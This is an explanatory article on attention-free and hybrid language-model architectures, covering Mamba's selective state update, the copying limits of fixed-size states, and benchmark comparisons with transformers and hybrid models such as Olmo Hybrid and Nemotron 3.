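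Making the weights depend on the text does not guarantee a good model either. In *Gaussian Mixture Attention* (Huang and Raza, 2026), each token writes its value into a fixed number of memory slots and reads from them, and the model computes the choice of slots from the token. On next-token prediction with WikiText-103, this method did better than two older linear-time versions of attention but worse than standard attention and Mamba.

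### A state that the text controls

Recurrent models carry a running state forward, as Badger's restricted mixer did with a decay rate $\lambda$ that was the same for every text. RWKV is closer to attention. In its fourth version, each token gets one score, which is the same for all later tokens, much like the one-score-per-token variant that Xue and colleagues tested. The score's influence fades at a learned rate, the layer divides by the sum of the scores, and the current token gates the result.

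Mamba lets the text control the fading as well. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update in its second version, Mamba-2, as

$$s_i = \alpha_i\, s_{i-1} + \gamma_i\, B_i\, x_i, \qquad y_i = C_i \cdot s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\Delta_i A}, \quad \gamma_i = \Delta_i$$

Here $s$ is the state, $x_i$ is one channel of the input, and $A$ is a negative number. The layer computes $\Delta_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$ from the current token, which is why people call such a state-space model selective.

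Suppose that $A = -1$, the state is $(2, 1)$, the input is $x = 1$, $B = (1, 0)$ and $C = (0, 1)$. If the token produces a small $\Delta$ of 0.1, the layer keeps 90% of the old state and adds little:

$$s = 0.90 \times (2, 1) + 0.1 \times (1, 0) = (1.91,\ 0.90), \qquad y = 0.90$$

If it produces a $\Delta$ of 2, the layer erases most of the old state and writes the new input strongly:

$$s = 0.14 \times (2, 1) + 2 \times (1, 0) = (2.27,\ 0.14), \qquad y = 0.14$$

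$\Delta$ sets how much the layer forgets, $B$ sets where new information goes, and $C$ sets which part of the state the layer reads.

Writing out all the steps gives the weight on token $j$ at position $i$:

$$(C_i \cdot B_j)\;\gamma_j\;\alpha_{j+1}\,\alpha_{j+2}\cdots\alpha_i$$

The first factor is a dot product between a vector from the receiving token and a vector from the earlier one, like the dot product of a query and a key in attention. The rest is decay controlled by the tokens after $j$. Lahoti and colleagues point out that without the decay, this is linear attention. Mamba has no softmax and never builds a table of scores, but its mixing matrix depends on the text about as much as attention's does.

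There is some evidence that trained Mamba models even favor the same tokens as transformers. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much influence each token of a document has in four Mamba models, with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with how much attention it receives on average across a set of transformers. The rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for a single transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose own attention was part of the average. The study calls its evidence narrow because it had only this one transformer as a baseline and some of the documents were machine-generated.

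### Why a fixed-size state limits copying

Unlike a transformer's cache, Mamba's state stays the same size as the text grows. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that this limits how much text such a model can copy, using a simple counting argument. After reading a string, the model is in one of $|S|$ possible states, and everything it writes from then on follows from that state. It can therefore reproduce at most $|S|$ different strings. If there are $D$ possible tokens and the string has $L$ of them, all equally likely, the chance of an error is at least

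$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

The number of strings grows exponentially with $L$, so the state needs bits in proportion to the length of the text, as in Arora and colleagues' bound for recurrent models. The argument holds for any number of parameters. By contrast, a two-layer transformer can copy random strings with a width that grows only with the logarithm of their length.

Real models fail long before they reach this bound. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In their experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from a hundredth of the examples that Mamba needed. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to almost zero as soon as the test strings were longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined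 gradually.

Another pair of tests makes the cause clearer. The model reads a string and a short key, and has to give the letters that follow the key in the string. When the key came after the string, Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, it was perfect, because it could look for the key while reading and ignore everything else. A selective state has to filter the text as the model reads it, whereas attention can select from the earlier text after the model has read the question.

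Trained language models show the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of their size, so average loss again did not reveal the problem.

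A masked mixer fails at lookup because its fixed weights can't select an earlier vector by its content, even though every earlier vector is still available. Mamba, a recurrent model, can select by content, but it fails when its state hasn't kept the relevant information.

### How attention-free models score in 2026

Lahoti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-edu, with 2,048 tokens of context and nearly equal parameter counts. Gated DeltaNet is a linear attention layer that erases the value stored under a key in its state before writing a new one. Mamba-3 has a basic version and a stronger one, shown in the table, that writes and reads several vectors per step.

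| Parameters | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180M | 16.89 | 16.52 | 16.76 | 16.46 |
| 440M | 13.03 | 13.01 | 13.00 | 12.72 |
| 880M | 11.42 | 11.37 | 11.35 | 11.11 |
| 1.5B | 10.51 | 10.45 | 10.47 | 10.24 |

This is stronger evidence than the Pile results, because it covers nearly seven times as much training data and the ranking hardly changes with size. On average prediction, attention-free models at this scale match or slightly beat transformers. On LAMBADA, a test that every model with fixed weights failed, Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters predicted 51.7% of the last words correctly, compared with 50.3% for the transformer of the same size.

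Extracting facts from documents is a different story. These are scores for the basic Mamba-3 and the other models at 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 46.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 39.1 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 40.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet with some attention | 54.6 | 58.8 | 41.7 |
| Mamba-2 with some attention | 58.2 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
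| Mamba-3 with some attention | 58.5 | 65.9 | 47.0 |

The models in the last three rows have one attention layer for every five recurrent ones. These attention layers removed the whole deficit on SWDE and FDA, the two tests of extracting facts from loosely structured documents. Lahoti and colleagues, who designed Mamba-3, predict that layers like theirs will mostly be used in hybrids for this reason.

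Equal-size comparisons of this quality stop at 1.5 billion parameters. Larger attention-free models exist, such as the 7-billion-parameter RWKV model that Arora and colleagues tested, but there was no transformer trained on the same data to compare it with.

### Large open models use hybrids

At larger scales, developers have mostly kept some attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H among recent hybrids. For a cleaner comparison, Merrill and colleagues built their own hybrid from Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 uses full attention in every fourth layer, and in the others each token attends only to a window of 4,096 recent tokens. They replaced the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

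The hybrid needed 35% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, it scored lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens (92.2 against 95.8) but higher at 64,000 (85.0 against 70.9). Part of the gain at 64,000 tokens came from a new way of extending the context. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9 at that length.

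The hybrid replaced only windowed attention, so the experiment shows that recurrent layers work better than short-range attention when combined with a few full attention layers. It doesn't show that Gated DeltaNet beats full attention. Recurrent layers may also add something that attention lacks, since Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

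Recurrence is good at simple tasks like tracking whether a text has contained an odd or even number of 1s. A state that rotates half a turn at each 1 does this exactly. Lahoti and colleagues gave Mamba-3 such rotations, and it solved the task on longer sequences than it had trained on, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model here with published details, an NVIDIA hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. It has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA reports accuracy similar to that of other open models and 1.6 to 5.9 times their throughput. The company attributes much of the speed to the hybrid design, which shrinks the attention cache.

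The mixer can't be the only reason, though. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) had its largest advantage, 7.5 times, over a Qwen 3.5 model, and that family is also hybrid. NVIDIA also ran Ultra and the models it was compared with on different software.

The choice of software affects memory comparisons even for tiny models. Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi (2026), in *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, trained three models with 10.94 million parameters on TinyStories. The recurrent model had a perplexity of 7.26, the transformer 6.93, and a hybrid with two layers of each kind 5.95. At 4,096 tokens, the recurrent model used 79% less memory than a transformer with a simple attention routine, but no less than one with an optimized routine.

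Recurrent layers save the most time on long outputs. In Lahoti and colleagues' measurements, Mamba-3 and an optimized Llama model with about one billion parameters were equally fast on sequences of 512 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the Llama model took seven times as long to process the prompt and generate text, although it processed the prompt itself faster than Mamba-3 at both lengths.

The quality gap between hybrids and purely recurrent models can be small on ordinary benchmarks. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which improves the erasing and writing rule, reports an average of 53.1% on nine benchmarks without attention and 54.0% for a hybrid that uses only windowed attention. Such benchmarks mostly don't test lookup, where attention layers help most.

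### Two ways to read the results

These models are good evidence that language models don't need the *softmax* to predict well on average. Mamba-3 has neither a softmax nor a table of scores, yet it has lower perplexity than a transformer of equal size at four sizes.

The attention-free models that keep up all have input-dependent mixing, which is also evidence that language models need it. The most direct support comes from Arora and colleagues, who found that a long convolution without gates did far worse on the Pile than Hyena, which has gates.

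The best counterexample is Badger and Roland's Toeplitz mixer, which used much wider vectors and beat Hyena and Mamba-2 at equal compute on short contexts. Lahoti and colleagues instead compared models with equal parameter counts. Extra width can apparently substitute for input-dependent mixing when compute is limited and the text is short. No one has shown that this holds at billions of parameters, and the scaling results for lightweight convolutions suggest that it doesn't.

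It is harder to say what the attention layers contribute to a hybrid. They add both a softmax and a memory that grows with the text, and the argument of Jelassi and colleagues is only about memory. Standard attention layers always supply both, so hybrids that use them can't separate the two explanations. Testing a layer that stored every earlier token but searched them without a softmax would separate them.
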